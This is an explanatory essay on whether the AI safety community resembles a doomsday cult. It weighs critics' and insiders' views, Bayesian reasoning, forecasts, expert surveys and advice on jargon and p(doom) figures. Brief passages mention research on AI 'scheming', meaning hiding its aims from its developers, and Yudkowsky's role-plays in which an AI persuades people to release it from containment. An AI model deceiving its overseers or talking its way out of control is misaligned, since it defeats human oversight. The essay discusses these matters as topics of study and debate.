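# The worry that AI safety looks like a doomsday cult, and the advice on how to present it

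## Who says AI safety looks like a cult, and what they mean

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders, campaigners and forum writers who work on the most severe of those harms, above all existential risk (x-risk), which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects. Since long before chatbots were widely used, people have compared this community to a doomsday cult, a closed group that expects the world to end and lives accordingly. Some who make this comparison oppose regulating AI or build it themselves. Others belong to the community or are close to it, and make the comparison reluctantly.

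On 1 September 2022, fergusq posted "Reasons for my negative feelings towards the AI risk discussion" to the main forum of effective altruism (EA), a movement to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning. Friends of fergusq had founded the local EA group. fergusq went to meetings for a while and then stopped, but the friends rearranged their whole lives around the movement. A major reason they grew apart was the friends' belief that AI might end humanity. fergusq wrote that their behaviour brought to mind "Scientology more than a charity", but added that no insult was intended and that the friends might turn out to be right. The EA Forum lists the post on its *AI risk skepticism* page, along with more than a hundred others.

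fergusq, who had worked with language software at a university and a company, remarked in the post that the AI people encounter at work "hardly even works". That remark soon became outdated, as ChatGPT came out three months later. The observations about the friends do not depend on it.

### Rationalists, effective altruists and p(doom)

One of the community's two main sources is the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about 25 years ago. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, many of today's prominent researchers say his essays on existential risk and his Harry Potter fan fiction drew them into the field. In 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a web forum for people who want to reason better. Its regulars and their friends became known as the rationalists.

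Effective altruism supplied most of the money. Coefficient Giving, a funder with close ties to the movement, has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on advanced AI, and it is also the main funder of Transformer. Effective altruists, rationalists and AI safety researchers overlap, but many effective altruists work on malaria nets, and many AI safety researchers would call themselves neither rationalists nor effective altruists. A critic who says "cult" may mean any of the three, and often does not specify which.

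Outsiders tend to notice early on that members of the AI safety community ask each other for their p(doom), the probability a person would put on AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The number expresses a personal judgement, not a measurement. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who heads Alignment Science at Anthropic, tweeted that his own figure was above 10% within the next decade. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport treated the tweet as something close to a threat, though 10% is an unremarkable answer inside the community.

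### Three claims in one word

People who call the AI safety community a cult may mean that it looks like one, that it works like one, or that its beliefs are false because it resembles one. Each claim needs different evidence and can be true without the others. A convent may look like a cult to an outsider but treat its members well, while a sales organisation may look ordinary but isolate its recruits and drain their savings. According to tradition, the Pythagoreans kept secrets, revered their founder and refused to eat beans, but none of this makes the Pythagorean theorem false.

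fergusq's post makes all three claims without separating them. The remark that the friends' behaviour "pattern-match[es] to a cult" is about looks. The next point is closer to a claim about how the group works. fergusq had asked an AI safety researcher why their organisation did not publish in scientific journals, and the answers included that outside scientists would not understand the research and that publishing it might be dangerous. To fergusq this sounded like secret knowledge for the enlightened. Finally, fergusq asks why anyone should trust their friends about AI when researchers they respect say to stay well away from those friends, which uses the group's standing to judge the credibility of its beliefs.

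The post also contains a separate complaint, that nobody can disprove a prediction about a technology that does not exist yet, just as nobody can disprove God. This is an objection to the argument for AI risk, and its strength does not depend on what the people making the argument are like.

The sociologists Rodney Stark and William Sims Bainbridge used "cult" for a religious group that is new to its society and in tension with it, as opposed to a sect, which breaks away from an existing church. The first Christians would fit this definition, which doesn't imply harm, but the everyday use of the word implies a good deal of it. Brailey (2007), in *Common Properties of Potentially Destructive and Dangerous Cults*, relays the psychologist Margaret Singer's list of warning signs. The first is an authoritarian structure in which the leader is the supreme authority and members cannot appeal to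 anyone outside the group.

Eileen Barker, a sociologist who has studied new religions for decades, offers a more careful list. Her signs of possible danger are that a movement cuts itself off from society, its members increasingly depend on it for their view of reality, other people make members' important decisions, it draws sharp lines between "us" and "them" which nobody may discuss, its leaders claim divine authority, and it pursues a single goal without reservation. These signs suggest a working definition of a cult as a closed group whose members come to depend on it, or on its leader, for their picture of the world and their major decisions, and may not question its central beliefs. LessWrong users have applied Barker's list to themselves, and one thought that two to four of the six signs fit.

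Many scholars avoid the word "cult" and write "new religious movement" instead. "Cult" has become an accusation, so people who use it judge a group before describing it. The word also suggests that thousands of very different groups share a nature and a danger, when most of them are small and harmless. *How to prevent EA from ever turning into a cult*, an anonymous EA Forum post, reports that its author looked for an established academic definition or checklist and found none. The author stayed anonymous to avoid becoming the first name people associate with "EA as a cult".

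### Insiders and near-insiders

The earliest warning came from LessWrong's founder in December 2007, before the site existed. *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult* (Yudkowsky, 2007) discusses a news report that Wikipedia's top administrators were using a secret mailing list to hunt down critics. Yudkowsky argues that looking for a hidden flaw in the project of organising the world's knowledge would be correspondence bias, which means explaining by character what the situation already explains. Because people favour their own side, and admiration for an idea reinforces itself until the idea seems to explain everything good, he expects any group with a cause to drift towards cultishness unless it works against the drift. The summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult*, part of a later series revisiting the old posts, applies the point to the rationalists themselves: "Simply basing a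 group around the idea of being rational is not enough."

Yudkowsky's second post on the subject, which *[SEQ RERUN] Cultish Countercultishness* dates to 30 December 2007, instead criticizes the nervous question newcomers tend to ask about an odd group, which is whether it is a cult. He thought this a poor question, if only because a real cult would also answer no. It is better, in his view, to look directly at whether the group's reasoning is sound and whether it does awful things to its members. This is good advice, but following it takes much more time than most strangers will give.

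In 2022, Yudkowsky published a post, usually called "Death with Dignity", in which he wrote that humanity would probably not survive AI but should at least make sensible efforts to survive. One commenter described a greatly respected brother who had decided not to worry about AI risk because Yudkowsky gave off "culty" vibes. The brother had two main examples. One was Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who failed to help create it, which Yudkowsky had banned people from discussing on LessWrong. The other was Yudkowsky's refusal to publish transcripts of role-playing games in which he played an AI and talked people into letting it out of its box.

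The brother had decided that the arguments were not worth his time, which the commenter defended, but he had not concluded that they were false. Hardly anyone studies Scientology's doctrines before dismissing them, and few people consider this a failing. So people can dismiss a group without hearing its arguments because it looks like a cult, even if they would never say that looking like one makes it wrong.

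Other insiders worry about how the movement is structured. In the same week as the fergusq post, a forum member called sawyer argued that EA relied too much on personal connections. Most of the money came from a few sources that shared networks, and many took no unsolicited applications. According to *EA & LW Forums Weekly Summary (28 Aug − 3 Sep 22’)* (2022), sawyer listed a "cult-ish" reputation among the costs, along with a lack of diversity and the difficulty of criticising the movement from within. Also in 2022, Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect disaster from AI, and said that after 21 years he was still the only person able to write such a list. An EA Forum reader was not sure he was wrong, but still found the dynamic cult-like and wanted the community to monitor itself for groupthink.

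Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, told Transformer that her academic colleagues used to view AI safety with the suspicion one feels towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". She also called it a "super, super hot topic" among students, so the suspicion seems to have faded, at least in computer science, as the subject became respectable.

### Opponents, critics and a rival

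The best-known hostile version is Marc Andreessen's June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, wrote that concern about AI risk had turned into a cult, and that everyone in the San Francisco Bay Area could see it. He went through a definition of millenarianism phrase by phrase, adding the AI equivalent of each. Millenarianism is the belief that society is about to be totally transformed and that a devoted few will bring this about or survive it. He concluded that people with such extreme beliefs should not be deciding the law.

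Elsewhere in the essay, Andreessen also argued that a machine has no motives and so will not decide to kill anyone. Having decided that the fear of AI is baseless, he used the comparison to a cult to explain why intelligent people hold it. That explanation depends on his argument that the fear is baseless, because a reader who thinks the danger is real will see no need for it.

Critics of the technology industry have used similar language for nearly opposite political ends. Émile Torres, a philosopher who once promoted the movement's ideas about the far future, has become its most persistent opponent, and Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’* calls Torres's target an "apocalypse cult". An essay from the Social Science Research Council places "AI doomers" (a mostly hostile label for people who think an AI catastrophe likely) beside a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for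 the apocalypse. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) has chapters titled "The prophet" and "The gospel according to Harry Potter". Duncan says the most of the three about conduct, accusing the rationalist community of having incubated "abusive experiments" and race science. He thinks this matters because the community's alumni now want the public to trust them about AI. Someone could accept all of this and still think the alumni are right about the danger.

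Ben Goertzel makes a more political charge. Shapira's *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* introduces him as one of the people who turned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, into a field of research. Goertzel knew Yudkowsky in the field's early days and expects superintelligence to be good for us. He was provoked when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning that AI companies were gambling with everyone's lives. Coxon's post drew more than 150 million views within two days (Forlini, 2026).

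A week later Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argued that Coxon was a long-time believer who had joined the AI companies with his mind made up, and not, as the press had it, a programmer who became frightened by his own work. In his account, Coxon left when it would have the most effect, with the help of "an organized ideological group". As evidence, Goertzel cites Coxon's 2021 fellowship at a London college of "political technology" that had reportedly taken EA money, and his 2022 scholarship from the foundation of EA's largest donors. He also notes that 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organisation, advises people to take jobs at AI companies and change them from inside.

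If the details are accurate, this is decent evidence that Coxon moved in EA circles before working on large models. It is much weaker evidence that anyone coordinated the resignation, and Goertzel says only that the timing is "probably" no coincidence. He also grants that Coxon is sincere and technically very good.

Goertzel is not a neutral judge of secular religion, either. *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (Religion News Service, 2026) covers his own philosophy, cosmism, alongside rationalism and EA. Cosmists look forward to humans merging with technology, which Goertzel expected to fulfil "most of the promises of religions". The hope that machines will bring salvation is at least as easy to find among people who want to build AGI quickly as among those who want to stop it.

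### What they point to

Despite their differences, these people repeatedly point to the same few features. The social circle is closed. Transformer reports that it would be hard to find an AI safety researcher in the Bay Area without close friends, colleagues and lovers in the same office or at a leading AI company. Members also share a private vocabulary, which includes "infohazards" (ideas that do harm just by being known) and "updates" (changes of mind) as well as p(doom), and they refer to "the Sequences" as if everyone had read them. They have rituals too, such as the Secular Solstice, a midwinter gathering with songs and speeches about humanity's future.

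AI safety also has a founding figure, Yudkowsky, whose writing can look like scripture. Several people interviewed for Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* called the Sequences, his long series of essays on reasoning, the raw material for a cult. The series includes both of his 2007 warnings about cults. Asterisk adds that Yudkowsky has shown little interest in leading one, since he keeps his distance from community-building and surrounds himself with people who disagree with him. It also reports that some of his readers arrive already looking for an authority to trust.

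The last two features, a coming end and a small group of people who might avert it, do the most to make the comparison persuasive. Unlike the others, they are part of what the community believes about the world. Members could find other housemates, drop the slang and cancel the solstice without changing their minds about anything, but they could only shed these two features by ceasing to believe that AI may soon kill everyone and that few people are working to prevent it.

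## Does the resemblance count against the community or its claims?

People have often predicted a coming end that a few might avert, and nearly all of them have been wrong so far. *The AI messiah* (Briggs, 2022) bases an argument on that record. In its opening example, a man tells you that God is coming to earth, perhaps in 200 years, perhaps in 20. If people are ready, they will have heaven on earth, and their descendants may spread across the galaxy. If they are not, everyone will die, or worse. You dismiss him because people have made many such announcements and none has come true. Briggs then replaces God with a superintelligent AI and argues that, because the story has the same form, you should dismiss it too unless you have some other reason to think it is different.

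Briggs gives arguments of this form a weight "very close to zero". Surveys of experts would not change that weight much if the experts belonged to the community making the claim or a neighboring one, since trusting such people about earlier prophecies would have misled you. This argument uses the outside view, which means judging a claim by how similar claims have fared and not by its own arguments. If the argument is sound, it holds even if nobody in AI safety behaves like a cultist.

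### Similar to what?

How much the resemblance counts against the claims depends on which other claims count as similar. One commenter under the post compared them to a physicist warning in 1942 that atomic weapons are coming, a doctor warning at the start of a pandemic, and a scout telling the Aztec court in 1519 that strangers have landed in giant boats. Another pointed out that warnings about climate change fit Briggs's template almost phrase for phrase. If the form of a story could refute it, those warnings would be refuted too, so the argument proves too much. However, the commenters picked their examples knowing how they had turned out, and none of them ended in human extinction. A sceptic could draw up an equally good list of failed predictions, such as the population collapse that was supposed to come before 2000 and the catastrophe expected when the Mayan calendar ended in 2012.

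Briggs replied that the comparison should be limited to claims that a godlike being will soon bring either paradise or death. Briggs later conceded that people from cultures shaped by Christianity or Judaism may use this form to express large hopes and fears, and that nobody should become complacent about AI because of it. This concession weakens the argument considerably, because if the form comes from the storyteller's upbringing, it carries little information about AI.

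The record of failed prophecies is also skewed by a selection effect. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, by an undergraduate in philosophy and religious studies, points out that nobody can look back on human extinction. Anyone able to check the record will therefore find that every prediction of extinction failed, however dangerous the past was. This doesn't apply to prophecies of a Second Coming, because people would have been around to notice it.

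Another reply criticizes the argument's reliance on modest epistemology, the view that you should not trust your own reasoning when people who look much like you have reasoned their way to error. One commenter argued that a consistently modest person would see a one-in-three chance of being asleep right now, and would give Christianity a 31.1% chance of being the true religion and Islam 24.9%. Hardly anyone lives like this. But if you reject modesty and still want to be right, you need a better than average way of thinking. The commenter claimed to have one on the grounds that the AI risk community reasons more carefully than most people who expect an apocalypse, but most of those people would say the same about themselves.

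Another response is to look at the AI itself. Another commenter wrote that you would take the man in the street seriously if he could show that prayers to the approaching god already work, that anyone can learn the rituals, that companies earn billions from industrial prayer, and that the prayers work better every year. This counters the charge that the god is imaginary, but it does not show that AI is dangerous. Showing that takes further arguments, above all about whether people can control the aims of systems more capable than themselves.

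Most people, such as a busy official or journalist, will not examine those arguments, so for them the character of the group making the arguments is evidence. A patient who takes a medicine on a doctor's word has reason to care whether the doctor is reliable, but someone who can check a claim directly does not need to know about the person making it. Many effective altruists also rely on other people's judgment about AI. One commenter who had asked a lot of them why they worried about AI reported that among the first answers was that many smart people were worried.

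### A worked example

Bayes' theorem can show how much evidence the resemblance provides. The odds on a hypothesis after seeing some evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the method.

Suppose a stranger thinks there is a 20% chance that a group warning of catastrophe reached its view by weighing the evidence soundly, and an 80% chance that social pressure was the main cause. The odds on sound reasoning are 1 to 4, or 0.25. The stranger then notices the group's urgent, alarmed tone. Perhaps 90% of sound groups would have such a tone, and 95% of unsound ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.95, or about 0.95, so the odds fall to 0.24 and the probability to 19%. The stranger learns almost nothing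 from the urgency, because anybody who expected a catastrophe would be urgent. The same is true of asking for money, recruiting, working long hours and talking about little else. These five clues aren't independent, since each follows from the belief, but even if they were, and each had the same likelihood ratio, together they would lower the probability only from 20% to 16%.

If the group refuses to let outsiders check its work, as 20% of sound groups and 80% of unsound ones might, the ratio is 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25, and the probability that it is sound drops from 20% to about 6%. If the group instead invites outside checks, the ratio is 0.80 / 0.20, or 4, and the probability rises from 20% to 50%.

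These are probabilities that the group reasons well, not probabilities of an AI catastrophe. If the stranger had other grounds for putting the chance of catastrophe at 5% before hearing of the group, then learning that the group is a cult should return the estimate to 5% and no lower. The stranger would have reason to disregard the group's testimony, but the earlier grounds never depended on it.

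Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, traces the idea that AI is the most transformative technology of all time to a set of cult-like beliefs, and objects that mainstream debate treats that idea as settled. She is right that an idea isn't settled just because investors like it. But economists can measure AI's effects on work and output regardless of who first predicted them.

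### Can the forecasts fail?

Inviting people to check a claim means little if no check could count against it, which was fergusq's complaint about predictions of AI disaster. The undergraduate's essay turns this complaint into a test in which people who predict an apocalypse must show how their prediction differs from the failed ones, and why the difference makes them credible. Climate scientists pass this test, since all 17 climate models in one review of work published between 1970 and 2000 correctly projected warming, and ten matched the observed rate. The undergraduate thought AI researchers failed it because their field had a history of promising too much. One example was Japan's Fifth Generation Project, which cost $850 million and ended in 1992 "with a whimper".

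That history is now a poor guide to how fast AI improves, and some forecasters have since started to keep the kind of record the essay asked for. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described how AI might develop through 2027, included numerical predictions, and planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, graded their own work and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The scenario had placed the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence in 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

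Their forecasts have since moved the other way. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo brought forward his median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. A larger change came in November, after METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before and that AI itself probably caused most of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put the AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the original scenario. All of them now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. Before this, the earliest forecast among them gave only a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029.

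When a prophet's predicted date passes, the new one is nearly always later. The dates in these AI forecasts have moved both earlier and later, with published reasons, so outsiders can check them. But the forecasts are about what AI will be able to do. If an AI replaced every researcher in 2027, the forecasters would be right about speed, but that wouldn't show that the AI would kill anyone. A p(doom) of 10% is even harder to test, because everyone surviving would be about as consistent with it as with a p(doom) of 1%. fergusq's complaint therefore still has some force.

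Some insiders have worried about this too. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, posted in mid-2025, Valentine, a rationalist since 2011, proposed that the community "pause and seriously reconsider the focus on doom" if things still felt much the same in 2028. Valentine suspected that the talk of doom kept seeming to rise without getting anywhere, and that this might be partly because people had projected early emotional pain onto the world. Valentine admitted that this explanation would itself be hard to disprove, and also anticipated that if *AI 2027* turned out wrong, its defenders could excuse it by saying that publishing it had changed what happened.

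A commenter objected that Valentine had chosen the wrong year. Most people the commenter knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so a calm 2028 would not surprise them. Another commenter predicted that both sides would feel vindicated in 2028. Both could claim to be right, because the post contains two different tests. The first is whether 2028 feels like mid-2025, which it won't if METR's estimate is anywhere near right. The second is whether there are more signs of growing danger than of actual doom, which could easily be the case even if the danger is real.

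The November forecast has made 2028 a fairer test than it was, at least for the people who signed it. If 2027 ends without AI that can replace the best researchers, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, they will have been wrong about something they called likely. The exception for a deliberate slowdown is reasonable, but they could also use it to excuse a failed forecast. In *How I hope the EA community will respond*, a critic predicts that believers will explain disappointing progress by saying that safety measures held AI back. Forecasters could guard against this by stating now how large a slowdown would excuse them.

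### Worry outside the community

People outside the AI safety community also fear AI, which makes the community's closed circles a weaker explanation of the fear. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences, about 15% of those they contacted, and they published the results in 2024. One question, as quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), was how likely advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who answered it, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, so a minority gave much higher figures than the rest.

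Because the response rate was so low, worried researchers may be overrepresented. The sample is still far better than an audience that chose to attend a talk on the subject. Judging expert opinion by the people who come to AI safety events would give a badly wrong estimate. At the Harvard event in the 2026 paper, the audience's average before anyone spoke was 50.5%, on a slightly different question.

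Most of the surveyed researchers do not work on AI safety, which partly answers Briggs's objection to surveys of believers. It also means that many had not thought much about the question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey, found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. This makes their answers more independent of the community but also less informed. The answers are evidence that the worry extends beyond one social circle, but poor evidence of how large the risk is.

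The best-known people outside the AI safety community who share its worry are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and both men signed a statement that year ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Each had worked on the technology for decades before he became known for warning about it. The third winner, Yann LeCun, thinks the probability of extinction from AI is effectively zero. Counting laureates can't settle who is right, but Hinton's and Bengio's support makes it hard to dismiss the worry as a cult belief.

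### Does the community work like a cult?

Émile Torres argued in a long essay in December 2025 that effective altruism resembles a cult. Torres repeats the charge in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026), with examples that mostly concern leaders and money. These examples are worth comparing with Eileen Barker's signs of danger, such as other people making members' important decisions and a ban on questioning the group.

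Torres begins with Sam Bankman-Fried, who is serving 25 years in prison for fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. Over lunch in 2012, William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, persuaded him to take a highly paid job and give the money away. This looks a little like the sign about important decisions, and few charities advise their supporters on which career to choose. But giving someone career advice is not the same as controlling them, and one follower's fraud is weak evidence of how the movement treats the others.

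Torres also accuses MacAskill and others of hypocrisy and compares them to televangelists. In Torres's account, they spread the story that Bankman-Fried lived modestly when he had a $35 million penthouse, and MacAskill spoke on television about giving away half his income without mentioning his book's $10 million publicity budget. If the account is accurate, it is a good reason to distrust what these leaders say about themselves. But hypocrisy isn't one of Barker's signs, and plenty of politicians and company directors would fit the same description.

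Torres also writes that an organisation at the centre of the movement secretly bought a mansion in Oxfordshire for about $18.5 million, and that most members found out only because Torres tweeted about it. This is the strongest of the charges, since members cannot question what leaders hide from them. But once members knew, they asked on the movement's own forum why the organisation had bought it, which members of a closed group usually can't do. To the broader charge that the movement is a secular religion, Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* replies that atheists have looked for meaning in improving the world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and that this isn't sinister.

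What happens to people who want to leave is a more useful test than the leaders' spending. In *A hypothesis for why some people mistake EA for a cult*, an EA Forum user argues that a cult deliberately makes it hard to leave, for instance by moving members away or making them cut off other relationships, so that it can demand more of those who stay. In this user's experience, effective altruism does not do this, and fergusq left just by no longer going to meetings.

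Leaving can become hard without anyone intending it, though. Some researchers live with and date only one another, as Transformer reports, and a small circle of donors pays for much of the academic work and the main training programmes. Someone who stopped believing in the cause might lose their job, home and partner at once. *How to prevent EA from ever turning into a cult* adds that people award grants to those they go to parties with. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, so the outlet's criticism is hard to attribute to hostility.

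Some of the outside checks come from the same network. METR, whose estimate the November forecast draws on, has hired people from Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours, and its founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies. The estimate could still be right, but an outsider should not count METR and the AI Futures Project as two fully independent sources.

Much of the research also appears outside peer review. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, collected the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave for this: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, or they were too busy. None of these reasons involves the dangerous secrets fergusq heard about, and they suggest that the group neglects outside checks more than it refuses them. Machine learning researchers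 in general have largely given up journals for preprints, partly because reviewers are slow and some use ChatGPT to do their reviews. The AI Alignment Forum is more unusual, because researchers must win the trust of existing members before they can join, even if they work in the field professionally.

The community's habits do bear on its claims in research on "scheming", in which an AI hides its aims from its developers. Transformer cites a group of researchers who compare this work with attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language. They warn that in both cases, people who hoped or feared they would find something may have read too much into what they saw. A small, overlapping group of authors wrote most of the papers on scheming, and most of them already expected very powerful AI soon. The critics take the risk seriously and want stricter experiments. Readers have good reason to discount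 these results somewhat until people with other expectations have repeated them.

Insiders' reports about conduct are harsher. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, by Valentine, describes years of "ends justify the means" thinking, of deceit about what projects were for, and of calling outsiders "NPCs", after the background characters in video games. Valentine admits taking part and blames fear for making it easy to lose track of ordinary morality. This is one person's account and gives no names or dates, but it describes the sharp line between "us" and "them" on Barker's list.

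One effective altruist has suggested a view between Torres's and the forum user's, that the movement is not a cult but has enough of the ingredients that a member can easily go off and start one. These include devoting one's life to saving the world, giving away a large part of one's income and using words that only insiders understand. Several of these are good in themselves.

The cult comparison does fit some groups. In a 2025 Asterisk article on rationalist cults, Ozy Brennan, who is also a rationalist, discusses the Zizians, a tiny breakaway group that the authorities have linked to several killings, and Leverage Research, an organisation that some effective altruists call a cult. The Centre for Effective Altruism lists its dealings with Leverage among its mistakes. Groups like these drew members and ideas from the community, so it cannot dismiss them as outsiders. But they are a handful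 among many thousands of people, and nobody seems to have worked out how many such groups any young, idealistic subculture of that size would produce.

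## What people are advised to change

The AI safety community cannot control how its breakaway groups behave, but it can change how it talks, who speaks for it and how it does research, and many people have advised it to. Some of their advice would only make the community look better, and some would fix a real fault. A rough test is whether a change would still be worth making if no outsider ever noticed it. Letting strangers check experiments passes this test, but wearing a suit to a Senate hearing does not.

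Insiders have named many of the faults themselves. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews held between March 2023 and February 2024, in which 17 AI safety experts were asked what big mistakes the community had made. Nine thought the field relied too much on long theoretical arguments, above all those of Yudkowsky and of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Eight called it too insular, six said it could communicate better with the wider world, and four said its members did not think enough for themselves. These are minimum counts, because not every subject came up in every interview. All 17 already took existential risk at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from MIRI, which many of them criticised, was available to reply.

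### Words and numbers

Two of the eight who complained about insularity blamed jargon and science-fiction language. Terms like "x-risk", "p(doom)" and "HPMOR" (Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story) put newcomers off and give "culty vibes". PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, also thinks in-group jargon makes the cult explanation seem to fit. Its *The difficult psychology of existential risk* answers that the people warning about AI have no single leader, no dogma and no rituals, though the Secular Solstice might count as a ritual.

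Besides improving appearances, dropping jargon helps outsiders disagree with a claim. *In partial defence of p(doom)*, a forum post, mentions "weird outside-view cascades, keynesian beauty contests, and misguided attempts at aumann agreement games". In plain English, people copy one another's estimates, give the number they think their friends expect, or split the difference without hearing each other's reasons. Jargon is usually defended as saving time, and this translation is twice as long, but a stranger can disagree with it, for instance by pointing to friends whose estimates are far apart.

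King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, asks people worried about AI to stop using the term "p(doom)" altogether. It can mean the probability that AI kills us within ten years, within 200 years, or if someone builds superintelligence, and these numbers could be very different. King also thinks the term is poor rhetoric, because most people find both explicit probabilities and the idea that AI might kill everyone strange, and tend to reject both when they hear them together. Campaigners against nuclear war and climate change mostly kept their probability estimates for academic settings. For general audiences, King recommends sentences like "We're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology."

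Yudkowsky also dislikes the term p(doom). In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he says he spent two decades telling people to stop trading made-up AI timelines at parties, only for them to invent p(doom). He objects that any such number should depend on what people do about the danger, that two people with the same number may expect wildly different things, and that people use the number socially as "some sort of weird astrological sign". He would rather ask what minimum policy would prevent extinction. A commenter asked whose policy he meant and who would enforce it. Neel Nanda, another prominent safety researcher, declines to give interviewers a number because he thinks the custom of asking makes such numbers seem more important than they are.

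Critics further from the community question the evidence behind the figures. *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) responds to Hubinger's tweet. Gold argues that most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic will assume it is an expert estimate, but nobody has ever observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a track record of predicting one. Gold wants researchers to warn people and explain what could go wrong without giving a number.

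AI researchers give answers from 0% to 99%, and Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* argues that you would start to doubt cardiologists who disagreed that much about the same scans. The essay asks researchers to make claims that can fail, such as that a particular way of training AI will produce deceptive behaviour. It adds that governments fund pandemic preparedness without putting a single probability on the next pandemic. But everyone knows that pandemics happen, so officials can leave the number out without anyone wondering whether they mean one in ten or one in a million.

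People do wonder how large the risk from AI is, and this is the best reason for quoting a figure. "A serious risk" could mean 1% or 60%. *In partial defence of p(doom)*, which gives a figure of around 80%, points out that most people do not know how worried researchers are. An honest number tells them and leads them to ask why. A commenter under King's post added that many people used to dismiss the case for preventing extinction as "mathematical blackmail", since it multiplied a minuscule probability by an enormous number of future lives. Someone who says 10% is plainly not relying on a minuscule probability. A reply suggested saying that bad things are "likely" instead, but that would be false if the speaker means 10%.

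So a number is a good answer when someone asks how worried you are, but a bad way to start a conversation. Its usefulness also depends on the event, period and reasons given with it. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes at length a post in which Hubinger names an event (AI kills all humans) and a period (the next decade). The reason Hubinger gives is that Anthropic has no plan yet for making superintelligence safe and is not clearly on track to find one. That is a good reason to worry, but it doesn't explain why the probability should be 10% rather than 3%.

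Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of OpenAI's foundation, was more careful in a public lecture in November 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, he specified both the event, an AI takeover, and the year. He also said that developing AI as quickly and easily as possible would make a takeover "something like a coin flip", which ties the figure to a choice, as Yudkowsky recommends. But Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year*, begins by saying that a coin toss "may be the best odds we get", though Christiano gave those odds for the most reckless approach. Specifying what a figure refers to makes it less ambiguous only for people who hear the full statement.

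### Tone

A researcher may follow all this advice and calmly give the figure with its event, period and reasons, but Wennerberg (2026) argues in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* that most people will find the calm itself bizarre. He thinks Hubinger's tweet treats extinction as a fun fact, like the number of Anthropic employees who enjoy a particular card game. His other example is a long post by Buck Shlegeris, also a safety researcher, who gave a chance of maybe 20% that within a year AI would stop people living normally, "because you are dead or enslaved" or because of wars and bioweapons along the way. (Wilkins attributes the same words to Christiano.) Wennerberg thought Shlegeris had obscured the threat with dry qualifiers.

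Wennerberg writes that he would be out of his mind if he believed there was a 10–50% chance of human extinction next year. He finds Stop AI's protesters easier to understand. Some have chained themselves to OpenAI's gates, and some lived in homeless shelters to campaign. They seem "a little bit mad" to him, but nobody doubts their sincerity.

Neither Hubinger nor Shlegeris gave those odds. Hubinger's figure covers a decade, and Shlegeris's includes disasters that most people might survive. The complaint still holds, because a 10% chance of everyone dying within a decade would justify more alarm than Hubinger showed in the tweet.

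The usual advice is to sound measured. Four of the 17 experts thought some voices in the field were too extreme or weird, and one of the 17, Ben Cottier, wanted a higher standard of discourse and more empathy for the other side. But a calm speaker seems not to believe the warning, while a frantic one reminds listeners of doomsday prophets, and no tone avoids both reactions. David Krueger told the interviewer that the field was too scared of sensational phrases like "AI might take over", which get attention and state the concern clearly. Some of the calm may also be feigned. In his resignation post, Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while admitting their fear in private. If he is right, speakers who follow the advice improve their image by giving the public worse information.

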